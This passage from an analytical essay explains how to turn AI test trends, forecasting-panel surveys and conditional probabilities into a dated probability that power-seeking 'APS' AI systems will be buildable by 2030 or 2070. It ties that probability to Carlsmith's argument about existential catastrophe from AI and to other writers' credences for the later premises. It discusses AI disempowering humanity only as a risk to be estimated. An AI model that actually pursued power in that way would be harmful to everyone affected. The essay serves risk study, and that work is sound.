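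The answers would still lack a date, so the forecaster also needs a probability for each level of capability by the deadline. Suppose that at the end of 2030 there is a 20% chance that the longest projects the best system can reliably complete are a week long, a 40% chance that they are a month long and a 40% chance that they are a year long. An expert who thinks like Group A might put the probability that the capability condition is met at 30%, 50% and 80% for these levels, while one who thinks like Group B might put it at 10%, 15% and 25%.

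The first expert's probability for 2030 is 20% × 30% + 40% × 50% + 40% × 80% = 58%, and the second's is 18%. Even if the second expert became certain that systems would manage year-long projects, that expert's probability would rise only to 25%, so better forecasts of test results can't resolve a disagreement like this.

### What the forecasting panels expected

Forecasting panels skip these steps and ask for dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians from a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

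| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of 80% success on software tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |

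The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes below the experts' forecast.

Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, or one every 216 days over the 255 days left in 2026. That is slower than even METR's long-run trend of one every 196 days. The experts' next answer implies a much sharper slowdown. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only another 1.23 doublings, but their median year for reaching 8 hours was 2030, so each doubling would take 2.4 to 3.2 years. The medians may come from different people, and some may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks reliably. Still, it is hard to find a reason in the horizon data to expect growth to slow that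 much.

The AGI question describes a system that is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% probability that it does gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same adjustment to the quartiles gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. A system that met this definition would almost certainly meet the weak version of the capability premise, so someone who accepts these figures should give the weak version at least 60% by 2065, and probably much more.

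Since the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters seem to have mostly changed their minds about the date. Their median probabilities in 2022 were 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, while the 2026 figures are about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions differ.

Medians also hide much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. If a typical expert's uncertainty about a date has a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of ten years, the combined standard deviation is 14 years, so a forecaster who adopts the typical expert's range will be too confident.

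Asking forecasters about a vote adds another complication. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question, which asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, then corrected the error. Someone sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a majority vote, which could come years after the system appears.

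On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median dates for AGI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, while measured horizons kept growing. But by 2025 the expected wait for thresholds like those on Metaculus had already shrunk from 50 years to five, according to Sarma and colleagues. When a year passes without AGI, the median date should move slightly later, by between two and three months if the median wait is five years and the spread is the one used in the earlier examples. A larger move needs another cause, such as disappointment with progress in robotics, which some of the thresholds include but METR's tasks do not test.

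### Forecasters' record on AI progress

The 2022 tournament offers the longest record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

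LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025 about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. According to a comment on the report, however, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, including two that no earlier model had solved. The difference between 14% and 33% was therefore about three problems.

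Some people who followed METR's measurements did better. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* is a small play-money prediction market that lists 2 hours 17 minutes as the longest 50% horizon as of August 2025. Its traders gave about a 30% chance to a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's measurement for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is not very surprising given that forecast.

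These misses are not independent. If a single cause, such as greater spending, made AI progress from 2022 to 2026 faster than people expected, it would have produced errors on every benchmark. The institute may also have been more likely to publicise the striking misses.

### Underreaction or weak evidence

One explanation for the late AGI dates is that forecasters revise too little after each surprising result. A consistent forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, but for years most revisions have been towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then answered the same question nine months later. Of these, 74% moved by no more than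 one level, and the average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

The other explanation is that forecasters rightly treat test results as weak evidence about a far more demanding event. Greenblatt takes the tests seriously and expects extremely long horizons on easily checked software tasks, but he still thinks AI is unlikely to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Forecasters also have good reason to be cautious because agents struggle with research judgement and with writing code that maintainers will accept.

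The second explanation can't account for the misses on benchmarks and horizons, because forecasters were predicting the test results themselves. The record on those questions suggests that forecasters underreacted, but it doesn't show that their AGI dates are wrong by as much.

Suppose that in 2026 a panelist expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050, and that AI reaches the first milestone in 2027. This early result is compatible with two different forecasts for AGI. If only the progress up to that milestone was faster than expected, AGI should come three years earlier, in 2047. If all AI progress is four times as fast as the panelist thought, the 24-year wait from 2026 becomes six years, and AGI should arrive in 2032.

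For now, forecasters should use measured trends to project test scores and rely on experts mainly to judge what those scores mean for real work. Panels' forecasts of when AGI will arrive also deserve some weight, but they are not independent of the tests, since the panelists have seen the results.

### What record would tell them apart

The same people would have to forecast both test results and harder real-world milestones, and state in advance how each outcome would change their probability for the capability premise. Suitable milestones for the next few years might be software maintainers accepting AI-written patches as often as human-written ones, a leading conference accepting an AI-run study after blind review, or an AI agent breaking into a defended network in an authorised exercise.

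| What to compare | If forecasters underreact | If tests are weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world milestones | Arrive earlier than forecast, as test results do | Arrive about when forecast, even if test scores rise faster than expected |
| Revisions after a surprising test result | Smaller than the forecasters said they would be | As large as they said, though possibly small |

For example, a forecaster might give the middle version of the premise 20% by 2030, and say that they would raise this to 30% if a work-month horizon is reached by the end of 2027 and lower it to 15% if not. These answers are consistent only if the forecaster gives the horizon a one-in-three chance. If METR then measures such a horizon, a forecaster who moves only to 22% has underreacted by their own standard, while one who moves to 30% has not, even if others think the change is too small.

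The Forecasting Research Institute has tried part of this. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with very different views searched together for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The record would need many milestones that don't all depend on the same advance. If forecasters give each of 20 independent milestones a 20% chance and ten of them happen, the forecasts are almost certainly too low, because ten or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time if the forecasts were accurate. But if the milestones are so closely related that they amount to four independent events, and two of those happen, the evidence is much weaker, because two or more would happen 18% of the time even if the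 forecasts were accurate. Twenty programming benchmarks would therefore be a much poorer test of forecasters than a few milestones each in software, research, persuasion and security.

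## Combining the estimates into one dated probability

Whether the estimates come from test trends, experts or a forecaster's own judgement, the last step is to multiply them. The dated probability of the capability premise for the end of year T is:

F(T) = P(capability and planning) × P(strategic awareness, given capability and planning) × P(affordable, given all three)

Capability and planning share a single estimate because most of the evidence for both comes from the same tests. The other two estimates apply only to a system that already meets the earlier conditions.

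A forecaster with consistent beliefs would get the same answer in any order, but this order suits the evidence. Starting with cost would require estimating the probability that an affordable, strategically aware planner outperforms the best humans at something, and no test measures that probability.

Forecasters can check their estimates by reversing one of the conditional probabilities. In this example, the leading system is the most capable planner that is technically possible by the end of 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 45% chance of meeting the capability and planning conditions, a 95% chance of being strategically aware if it meets them, and a 75% chance of being strategically aware overall. These figures imply a 57% chance (45% × 95% ÷ 75%) that the leading system meets the capability and planning conditions if it is strategically aware. If 57% seems wrong to the forecaster,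 at least one of the other three figures needs to change.

### When abilities improve together

The chance that the leading system is both capable and strategically aware is 45% × 95% = 43%, where 95% is the chance that it is strategically aware if it is capable. Multiplying the two unconditional figures, 45% and 75%, gives 34%, which is too low because it ignores the dependence between them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

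One possible remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every state of its causes. Suppose that AI progress up to 2030 is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the leading system has an 85% chance of being capable and a 98% chance of being strategically aware. If it is slow, the chances are 5% and 52%. If the two abilities are independent once we know the speed of progress, the system has both in 83% of the fast futures and 3% of the slow ones, or 43% overall. Fast progress tends to bring both abilities, so a capable system is probably strategically aware too.

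Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to check. There might also be an arrow here from strategic awareness to capability, since a system that understands power should be better at business or military strategy.

The unconditional estimate for affordability may instead be too high. A leading system only slightly better than today's would probably be affordable, while one that outperforms the best humans might need a much more expensive training run. If the leading system has a 95% chance of being affordable overall but a 90% chance if it meets the other conditions, the calculation should use 90%. Multiplying all three unconditional figures gives 32% instead of the correct 38%, because the overestimate of affordability offsets only part of the underestimate of strategic awareness.

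### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

The unconditional figures alone are enough to bound the combined probability. In 100 equally likely futures, the leading system would be capable in 45, strategically aware in 75 and affordable in 95, so it can meet all three conditions in at most 45. It fails them in 55, 25 and 5 futures respectively. Even if these failures never overlap, they cover only 85 futures, so the system meets all three conditions in at least 15. The probability is therefore between 15% and 45%, however the conditions depend on one another.

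In general, the upper limit is the smallest of the individual probabilities. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the chances of failure, or zero if that is negative. With probabilities of 90%, 95% and 98% for 2070, the limits are 83% and 90%, so dependence matters much less for the later deadline.

The lower limit is valid only if every probability describes the same system. Even if a superb hacking program and a separate chatbot that understands power are both certain to exist, there might be no APS system.

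### Two readers

The next table shows the calculation for two imaginary readers of the same evidence. Their inputs are illustrative and apply to the middle version of the premise, in which "affordable" means only that some organisation can pay.

| | Trend-follower, 2030 | Cautious reader, 2030 | Trend-follower, 2070 | Cautious reader, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and planning | 45% | 10% | 90% | 65% |
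| Strategic awareness, given those | 95% | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Affordable, given all three | 90% | 80% | 99% | 97% |
| Capability premise | 38% | 7% | 87% | 60% |

The trend-follower expects horizons to keep growing and puts the probability at 45%. This is a 67% chance of reaching the horizon target by the end of 2030, taken from the grid of targets and doubling times, multiplied by a 67% chance that a system with that horizon has the capability. The cautious reader has seen agents do worse at real work than their scores suggested, and might reach 10% by multiplying a 40% chance of reaching the target by a 25% chance that a system that reaches it has the capability.

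Horizon data help little with an estimate for 2070, because every date in the grid falls before the end of January 2032. That estimate has to start from each reader's broader view of whether AI research will ever produce the capabilities the premise describes.

The readers' probabilities differ more than fivefold for 2030 but only about 1.5-fold for 2070, so they disagree mostly about timing. Four more years without an APS system should change the 2070 forecasts only slightly. If nobody can build one by the end of 2030, the trend-follower's forecast for 2070 should fall from 87% to 79% and the cautious reader's from 60% to 57%. Someone who had given the two views equal weight should then lower the trend-follower's to 40%, because that outcome had a 62% chance on the trend-follower's view and a 93% chance on the cautious reader's.

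### From the premise to the full argument

Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to 7.9%, so the probability of catastrophe by 2070 is 6.9% with the trend-follower's 87% and 4.7% with the cautious reader's 60%. Both are close to his original 5.1%.

People who disagree strongly with Carlsmith's total must therefore disagree mainly about the later premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares calls Carlsmith's total of 5% much too low, but replacing Carlsmith's 65% for the capability premise with Soares's 85% raises it only to 6.7%. Daniel Kokotajlo's credences for the later premises multiply to 57%, which gives the two readers totals of 49% and 34%. Ben Garfinkel's multiply to 1.4%, which gives totals of 1.2% and 0.8%.

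Some objections to the later premises would stand even if this one were certain. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that defenders of the argument must show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power would be useful to them. We can't determine from a time horizon whether they would do so.

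Carlsmith stresses that his numbers are for 2070 in particular, so every later premise needs a new credence for a 2030 deadline. Multiplying the trend-follower's 38% for 2030 by the same 7.9% would give 3%, which would greatly overstate the risk of catastrophe by the end of 2030. If the new credences multiplied to 0.5%, the trend-follower's total would be about 0.2%.

The 3% also misstates how much of the 2070 risk comes from early arrival, because Carlsmith assumed decades of alignment research when he set his credence for premise 3. Suppose the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is 15% if APS systems become possible by the end of 2030 and 7% if they become possible later. The trend-follower's total is then 38% × 15% + 49% × 7% = 9.2%, and the cautious reader's is 4.8%. The ratio between their totals rises from 1.5 to 1.9 because they disagree most about early arrival, which carries the most risk.

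### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one of the trend-follower's inputs at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Deadline and input | Original value | Values tried | Capability premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030: horizon target reached | 67% | 44% to 80% | 25% to 46% |
| 2030: target implies capability | 67% | 40% to 90% | 23% to 52% |
| 2030: strategic awareness | 95% | 70% to 99% | 28% to 40% |
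| 2030: affordable | 90% | 70% to 99% | 30% to 42% |
| 2070: capability and planning | 90% | 65% to 97% | 63% to 94% |
| 2070: strategic awareness | 98% | 90% to 100% | 80% to 89% |
| 2070: affordable | 99% | 90% to 100% | 79% to 88% |

The 2030 estimate depends most on the chance that a long horizon implies the capability, the input with the least direct evidence. The values for reaching the target correspond to a 50% and a 10% chance that the trend stalls. Affordability matters less, and its 90% probability may be too low, because horizon trends describe systems that companies have already paid for. For 2070, most of the uncertainty is about whether the capability ever arrives.

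Changing one input at a time can be misleading when the inputs depend on each other. A harder horizon target is less likely to be reached, but a system that reaches it is more likely to have the capability. In the grid, the chance of reaching a work-month by the end of 2030 is 75%, and the chance of reaching 16 work-years is 50%. If we assume a 67% chance that a system reaching either target has the capability, moving to the harder target lowers the capability estimate from 50% to 34%. If we instead assume 45% for the easier target and 90% for the harder one, the same move raises the estimate from 34% to 45%.

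The choice of target shouldn't affect the probability of the capability. Part of the difference arises because the multiplication leaves out systems that gain the capability without reaching the target, perhaps through persuasion. If there is a 10% chance of this in the 33% of futures where horizons fall short, the 45% rises to 48%.

The table's figures also apply only if nobody can build an APS system yet. If both readers gave a 30% chance that an existing system meets every condition, and kept their forecasts for the case where none does, their figures would rise to 57% and 35% for 2030, and to 91% and 72% for 2070. The cautious reader's 2030 figure is far more sensitive to this chance than to any doubling time, so anyone who reports 7% must be nearly sure that no existing system qualifies.

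### How wide a range to give

Setting all four of the trend-follower's 2030 inputs to their lowest values gives 9%, and setting all four to their highest gives 71%. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be low or high, each of these extremes has a one-in-16 chance. The other 14 combinations give between 12% and 50%.

The four inputs are probably not independent, because someone who is too impressed by AI progress may overestimate all of them. Carlsmith had the same problem with his own range of about 1% to 40%. Drawing each premise's credence at random from a distribution narrowed the range, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations. The trend-follower could reasonably report "38%, with a range of roughly 10% to 70%", where the range shows how far the answer could move with other defensible inputs.

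### Reporting the result

Touzet and colleagues describe a scale for reporting uncertainty, devised by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The lowest level only names a hazard. Higher levels give a single best estimate, then a curve showing the probability of each amount of harm, and finally a family of curves showing how much the experts or data sources disagree. A similar approach for the capability premise would give each reader's probabilities for several deadlines. An undecided person could average the two readers' results to get 23% for 2030 and 74% for 2070, but the 23% alone would not show that one reader gives 38% and the other 7%.

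The trend-follower's report for 2030 might contain the following:

- The claim: the middle version of the capability premise, by 31 December 2030, where "affordable" means that at least one organisation can pay.
- The estimate: 38%, with a range of roughly 10% to 70%.
- The data: test results and prices published by 30 November 2026, with the model and test behind each figure.
- The inputs: 67% for the horizon target, 67% for what it implies, 95% for strategic awareness and 90% for affordability, each given the ones before it.
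- The main assumptions: no existing system qualifies, and governments and developers do not stop progress.
- What would change it: the estimate rises to 50% if, by the end of 2028, software maintainers accept AI-written patches as often as human-written ones, and falls to 26% if they don't.

The last item assumes a 50% chance of the milestone, so that the two revised figures average to the current 38%.

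Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models regularly as new test results and incidents come in. A new model that continues the trend should barely change the estimate. A change in how evaluators measure horizons or a credible demonstration that an existing system qualifies would justify redoing the whole calculation.

### What a reviewer should look for

Several common mistakes resemble caution. The next table adds them one at a time to the trend-follower's calculation for 2030.

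| Mistake added | Capability premise |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Deducting for the same gap between tests and real work twice, which cuts the second 67% to 50% | 29% |
| Using the unconditional 75% for strategic awareness | 23% |
| Requiring the system to cost less than human workers, which cuts affordability to 50% | 13% |

The final 13% looks moderately sceptical, although nobody has given a new reason for scepticism. Mistakes can also raise the estimate. Treating the horizon target as proof of the capability, for example, would give 57%.

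Other faults are easier to spot by comparing the forecaster's answers with one another. The probability must not fall as the deadline moves later, and a stronger version of the premise must not be more probable than a weaker one. The reviewer should also check that the forecaster hasn't combined a hacking result from GPT-6 Astra, an awareness score from a Gemini model and the low price of a small model as if they described one system.

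Rewording the questions can expose further problems. Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of things going well, partly to check whether the framing had affected his numbers. A reviewer could similarly ask for the probability that each condition fails. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for any condition would give 73% for 2070 (90% × 90% × 90%). When asked about failure, they might notice that they don't believe there is a 10% chance that no capable planner will be affordable by then. Comparing the product with a direct estimate of the whole premise also helps. Neither is automatically right, and Carlsmith warns that merging steps can hide how many things have to be true at once.

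Finally, a reviewer should try to defend a very different answer. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe. For the trend-follower's 38%, the reviewer would make the best case for 5% and for 80%, and identify which input each case would change.
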